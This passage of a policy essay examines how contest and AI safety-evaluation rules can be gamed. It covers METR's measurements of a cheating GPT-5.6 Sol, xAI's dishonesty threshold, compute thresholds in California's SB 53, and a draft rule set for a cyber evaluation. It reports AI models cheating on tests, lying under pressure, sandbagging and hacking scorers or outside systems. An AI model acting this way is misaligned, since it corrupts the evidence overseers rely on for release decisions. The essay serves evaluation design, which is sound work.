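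The contest can do this because its judges pick winners by taste. A program that gets around the size limit in a funny way doesn't distort a measurement, and the judges can pass over a trick they find boring. Parameter Golf, by contrast, ranked entries by a measured score, and a single invalid score displaced all the valid ones.

Some of its methods would still work in other contests. The contest separates binding rules from guidelines, which describe what the judges prefer. An entry can depart from the guidelines without being disqualified. Both documents change between contests, and the guidelines have a version number and a line in the margin beside important changes. An organiser could use a guideline to discourage a doubtful method during a contest without banning it, then make the guideline a rule in the next one.

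IOCCC also asks anyone who plans to abuse a rule to say so in the entry and argue for it. It suggests submitting a second version that obeys the rule, in case the judges aren't persuaded. Submitting two versions would have suited himanshudongre, who offered to report the first-pass score if OpenAI rejected the second pass. If an entrant submits both scores from the start, they lose only the disputed gain when the organiser rejects the loophole, and the organiser knows which entries to look at first.

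The contest publishes a counting program for its size limit and a short description of how the program counts. If the two disagree, the program prevails. This rule works well when the organiser controls the program and entrants can test their work against it. It would have failed in Parameter Golf, where entrants could rewrite the scorer.

### Should the organiser keep some criteria secret?

An organiser who publishes every rule and test also tells competitors what to aim at. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) models this problem with a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, while her employer doesn't. If she also knows how much each task counts towards her pay, she can concentrate on whichever suits her. If she is uncertain about the weights, she has a reason to divide her effort more evenly, but her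 pay becomes riskier and she may need compensation for that.

OpenAI could have used this idea by announcing that it would choose the final test at random, after the deadline, from several kinds of text. An entrant whose model did well only on web pages would then have risked a poor score. But the main purpose of Parameter Golf was narrower, and entrants with little money might have disliked a ranking that depended partly on a random draw.

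Keeping a set of fresh web pages secret would have been simpler. A model trained on 80% of the old validation text would have lost its advantage on new pages, and so would AjAnubolu's frozen model. But new pages wouldn't have exposed a hashed cache or SLOT, because both produce impressive scores on any text. Catching those required examining how the program computed its probabilities.

Secret prohibitions are much harder to defend than secret test material. An honest entrant can prepare for unseen pages by building a model that predicts web text well, but she can't obey a ban she doesn't know about. The IOCCC lists several ways its judges examine a program, then adds "various other things only we know about". Such a clause is harmless in a humorous contest judged by taste, but in Parameter Golf it would have left every entrant in Maio's position, with a good score and no way to find out whether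 it would count.

The organiser can publish the rule and keep part of the check private. Entrants should know that their probabilities must sum to 1, but they don't need to know which positions the organiser will check. If they knew, they could submit a program that gives valid probabilities at those positions and invented ones everywhere else.

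## What rules should a safety evaluation have when a decision depends on it?

In Parameter Golf, the worst a bad ruling could do was give the record to the wrong entry. A bad rule in a safety evaluation can lead a developer to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, and the first mistake may do far more harm. If a wrongful release would do 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, delay is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Evidence that weak is enough to justify more testing, though not to ban a contest entrant.

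The competitor also has more say over the rules. Developers that publish safety frameworks decide for themselves which capabilities would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains in a technical report. SPEC's members write their own tests too, but they compete with each other, so each has a reason to object to a rule that favours a rival. When a developer drafts its own framework, no rival is involved to raise such objections.

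Some ordinary contest rules also help a developer that wants a low score. Terminal-Bench gives zero to an attempt that uses an exploit, so the entrant gains nothing from it. But in a test of dangerous abilities, the same zero makes the model look less capable and its release easier to justify.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

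METR's usual method is to fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A small invented example shows how much cheating can disturb the estimate. An agent makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths:

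| Human time | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 90%, 60% and 20%. They cross 50% a quarter of the way from 4 to 16 hours on a logarithmic scale, giving a horizon of about 5.7 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 90%, 80% and 80%. These never reach 50%, so the horizon is beyond the longest task and has to be extrapolated. Excluding the cheating attempts gives rates of 90%, 75% and 50% and a horizon of 16 hours, but the 50% rate comes from only four attempts.

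METR's real results followed the same pattern:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The top of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

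Each treatment has a different fault. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's results in Dreadnode's study suggest that this assumption can be badly wrong. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer instead of doing days of engineering. Leaving the attempts out tends to remove data on hard tasks, because agents tend to cheat on those, and METR was left with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

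The organiser therefore has to choose a treatment before testing. Suppose a framework required stricter safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below that threshold under one treatment and above it under the other two, so anyone who chose the treatment after seeing the results would in effect be making the release decision. The organiser should also publish all three results, as METR did, because a wide spread shows that the test didn't settle the question. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

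METR still had to reach a conclusion about risk. It used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Cheating on those benchmarks would have raised the model's scores, so it wouldn't undermine a finding that the model wasn't unusually capable, but deliberate underperformance would. When METR assessed the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, it could support its low-risk verdict with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (interval 75 to 350 minutes).

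OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR understood that the review was only a check for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI can catch a model that cheats and conceals misbehaviour, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A maximum cheating rate would therefore be a poor condition for release, since a developer could meet it by training the model until the monitor stopped flagging anything.

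### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Elon Musk's company xAI once required a model's dishonesty rate on a public benchmark called MASK to stay below 1 in 2 as a condition of deployment. This threshold, set in a framework dated 30 December 2025 (xAI, 2025), was the only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model. A separate limit, for misuse, required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

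*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from accuracy, since a model that is sincerely mistaken isn't lying. The test first puts the model under pressure to lie, for instance by casting it as a press officer who would rather not admit to a product recall. It then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the answers.

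xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) counts a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer explicitly contradicts them. This is sensible for identifying individual lies, but it leaves a gap in the threshold. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 600 of 1,000 questions and lies on 450 of those. Its rate is 45%, which passes, although it lied in three quarters of the cases where anyone could tell. A model could also lower its rate by giving evasive answers.

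Grok 4.20 scored 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4, and xAI suggests that the improvement may come from following instructions better. In the same document, xAI attributes a new weakness to the same cause. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of tests, twice Grok 4's rate. One change in training may have improved the score that the release decision depended on while making the model easier to misuse.

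xAI also had discretion over several details that affect the score. It used a "modified version" of MASK without describing the changes. It gave no score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, which it also offered to users, because the test's instructions interfered with those of the individual agents. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that 1,000 of the benchmark's 1,500 questions are public and its makers keep the rest private. A developer could train on the public questions, so a threshold should depend on the private ones. The threshold should also specify the version of MASK, since Ren and colleagues revised their paper days after xAI published its framework.

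Even with a limit as loose as 50%, a critic could spot a breach. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, a week after first publishing the limit. In its safety document for the model, xAI didn't directly acknowledge the breach, but argued that the result wasn't a serious concern because the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and was meant for coding. That may be true, but the framework made no exception for coding models.

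The same critic argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the risk of a capable AI system pursuing harmful goals. This is a good reason to want a better test, but xAI's current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, does not replace MASK with one. The framework mentions neither MASK nor any numerical limit, and it bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including the reliability of the evaluations (xAI, 2026).

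xAI could fairly defend this as more honest than relying on one weak benchmark, and it had already warned in 2025 that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, much like a car with a defeat device. But an outsider could compare 71.9% with 50%, and nobody outside xAI can check an overall judgement. A safer rule would keep a number and let judgement make the decision stricter but never looser.

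### California's compute threshold

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a threshold based on training compute, which a developer can calculate before it has a model to test. According to the National Law Review, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. The count includes fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

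These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't prescribe how to test for these risks. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, developers must simply describe whether and how they assess and manage them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

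On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the figure includes training after the initial stage, so counting fine-tuning wouldn't bring these models up to 10^26. A commenter there notes that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more.

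If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and still needs a framework. But the law also requires a public report on each new frontier model, and a Claude model below the threshold doesn't count as a frontier model. A company that kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would escape both duties, however capable the models were. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a 2026 model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations by using 10^26 operations after 32 months, or 5 × 10^25 after 48 months.

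The law's defenders can reply that compute is easy to count and hard to hide. No capability test can be run until the developer has built the model. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the state to consider how early developers can tell whether they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The state's first report on whether to update the definitions is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state could keep the early warning that a compute threshold gives by covering any model that crosses either that threshold or a capability score.

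In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) suggests combining tests of a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring and its part in building new systems. He was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because of later training. Kaplan worries that a limit on loss alone would push developers to do more of that later training, which carries its own risks.

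A developer could also cheat on a loss limit directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of 2^−1000. Each one adds 1,000 bits to the total loss, which raises the average by one bit per token. The model would look far worse at prediction and so stay within the limit, but it would be almost as useful. Larsen and colleagues still think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

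SB 53 has another gap that compute can't fix. In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked an outside company. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, a model's use of deceptive techniques counts as a critical incident only outside testing, which may be one reason such cases can fall outside the law. A developer could therefore keep a dangerous model in evaluation for months and have little to report.

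OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, responded by asking California to close the gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. But the definition of an incident covers only conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, so an agent that destroyed an outsider's data without reading it might not count.

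### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

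The rule takes effect earlier if it also applies when a developer expects to cross the threshold. A developer that waits for proof that research has doubled in speed may already have trained its next model by the time it has that proof. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. The company could avoid triggering the rule by making no forecasts, or by making several privately and choosing the most convenient.

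A rule about speed also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a company's research gets 40% faster every year, and the threshold is double the previous year's speed. The company would never reach the threshold, even though after four years its research would be almost four times as fast as at the start.

Anthropic can reply that a company looking for excuses wouldn't have applied the threshold to itself before it had to. Outside evidence also supports some acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed Anthropic judged its models to be improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. As the title indicates, the public saw little of the evidence.

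Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a way to make such claims easier to check. The company has begun publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. A policy could go further and require the company to give those evaluators a written forecast every quarter. If the company repeatedly forecast no speed-up and one then appeared, the evaluators could take over the forecasting.

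### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security goes into more detail about testing than SB 53 does. xAI follows the chapter's terminology in its current framework and commits itself to these steps for each serious risk:

- gather evidence about the risk that doesn't depend on the model, such as past incidents and expert interviews;
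- run state-of-the-art evaluations of what the model can do and tends to do;
- model how harm could come about, then estimate its probability and severity;
- compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk that include a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable;
- keep monitoring after release.

xAI will repeat the full assessment at least once a year, and may run smaller evaluations after events such as a serious incident or an updated model. The Code also expects evaluators to work hard enough to bring out a model's real abilities, at least matching what a realistic attacker could achieve, and to guard against sandbagging. In most cases it expects independent outside evaluators to take part.

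Unlike a benchmark score or a compute limit, these duties address a developer's incentive to test half-heartedly. But the developer still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, so it could run excellent tests, find an alarming result and accept the risk anyway. Developers can argue that methods change too quickly for regulators to set fixed criteria, and the history of MASK at xAI gives this argument some support. The steps also don't specify how to count a cheating attempt, so two companies could follow all of them and report time horizons of 11 hours and more than 270 hours for the same model.

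### A rule set for a cyber evaluation

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to find out whether a model can break into computer networks without human help. It has built 40 simulated networks. If the model breaks into a quarter of them or more, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release. The rules could read as follows:

1. *Scope.* The evaluator tests the version the developer plans to release and a copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Further training requires a new test. The agent may attack only the machines named in each task. If it reaches any other machine, the evaluator stops the run and informs the machine's owner the same day.
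2. *Tools.* The agent may use all the software and manuals on its own machine. The test network has no outside connection. The evaluator chooses the harness, and the developer must hand over any harness in which the model does better.
3. *Purpose.* This test measures the most the model can do by itself to break into the named machines. Developers and agents may not defeat that purpose, either by scoring without the ability or by hiding it.
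4. *Breaches.* An attempt that scores through a breach counts as a success until the evaluator has closed the gap and rerun the task. The evaluator publishes the first results with such attempts counted as successes, counted as failures and left out, as well as the result after reruns.
5. *Evidence.* The evaluator keeps every command, file change, network connection and visible line of reasoning for five years. The developer may not train models on these records.
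6. *Decisions.* The evaluator decides whether an act was a breach. The developer may appeal within five working days to a panel of three, one of whom it appoints. It may remove trade secrets from the report, but not the scores, the number of breaches or the conclusion.
7. *Revision.* The evaluator reviews the rules every six months, and within a week of finding a gap that affected a result. A revision may correct the score of a finished test but not move its threshold.

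Suppose a developer's own tests show its model breaking into 12 of the 40 networks, or 30%. The developer could train the model to refuse hacking requests, but the copy that doesn't refuse would still reveal the ability. If the developer recommended a basic harness in which the model broke into only eight networks, it would be hiding the better harness, which the rule on tools forbids. It also couldn't delete an embarrassing score from the report.

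Training the model to do badly on anything that resembles a hacking test would be harder to catch. The purpose clause forbids this, but the evaluator would see only a mediocre agent. The evaluator could check for this by briefly training the non-refusing copy on separate practice networks. If its score jumps from 8 to 12 after very little training, the ability was probably there already, though the training may have taught it something new. The draft doesn't allow the evaluator to do this training, so the rule on scope needs another sentence: "The evaluator may train the copy further to look for hidden ability."

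The developer could reasonably object to the same rule, because it may update a model many times a year and a full test after each small change would be slow and expensive. The evaluator could instead test ten networks after a minor update and run all 40 only if the score rises.

Now take an agent that breaks into seven networks honestly, gets credit for six more by cheating and fails on the other 27:

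| Cheating attempts | Score | Over the 25% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 7 of 40, or 17.5% | No |
| Left out | 7 of 34, or 20.6% | No |
| Count as successes | 13 of 40, or 32.5% | Yes |

Under the rule on breaches, the developer has to plan for stronger safeguards while the evaluator repairs and reruns the six tasks. If the agent then solves four of them honestly, its score is 11 of 40, or 27.5%, and the safeguards are still needed. If it solves only two, its score is 22.5% and they aren't needed. The evaluator's faulty tasks would lose the developer some time, but the final decision wouldn't be based on a false result.

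The six breaches may not be alike, however. If the agent read an answer file that somebody had left on its machine, the rerun can safely replace the result. If it broke into the machine that runs the scorer, it breached the rule on scope but also demonstrated the ability the test was meant to measure. The rule on breaches therefore needs an exception that counts breaking into any protected machine as a success, even if the agent fails the repaired task on the rerun.

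An agent might also suspect that it is being tested and fail deliberately. This would break only the purpose clause, and a penalty wouldn't deter it. The transcript may contain a clue, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. But AISI found that visible reasoning often omits what matters. If the evaluator finds signs of deliberate failure, it should treat a low score as inconclusive and test for the ability in other ways, including the extra training.

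The last risk is that the test becomes too easy. Once a model breaks into 38 of the 40 networks, its score can't show how much more it could do, and the next model's score will be almost the same. The evaluator should start building harder networks well before then, perhaps when a model first passes 60%. METR's estimate of more than 270 hours, for example, came from a set of tasks that were already too easy to measure the upper limit of a model's ability.
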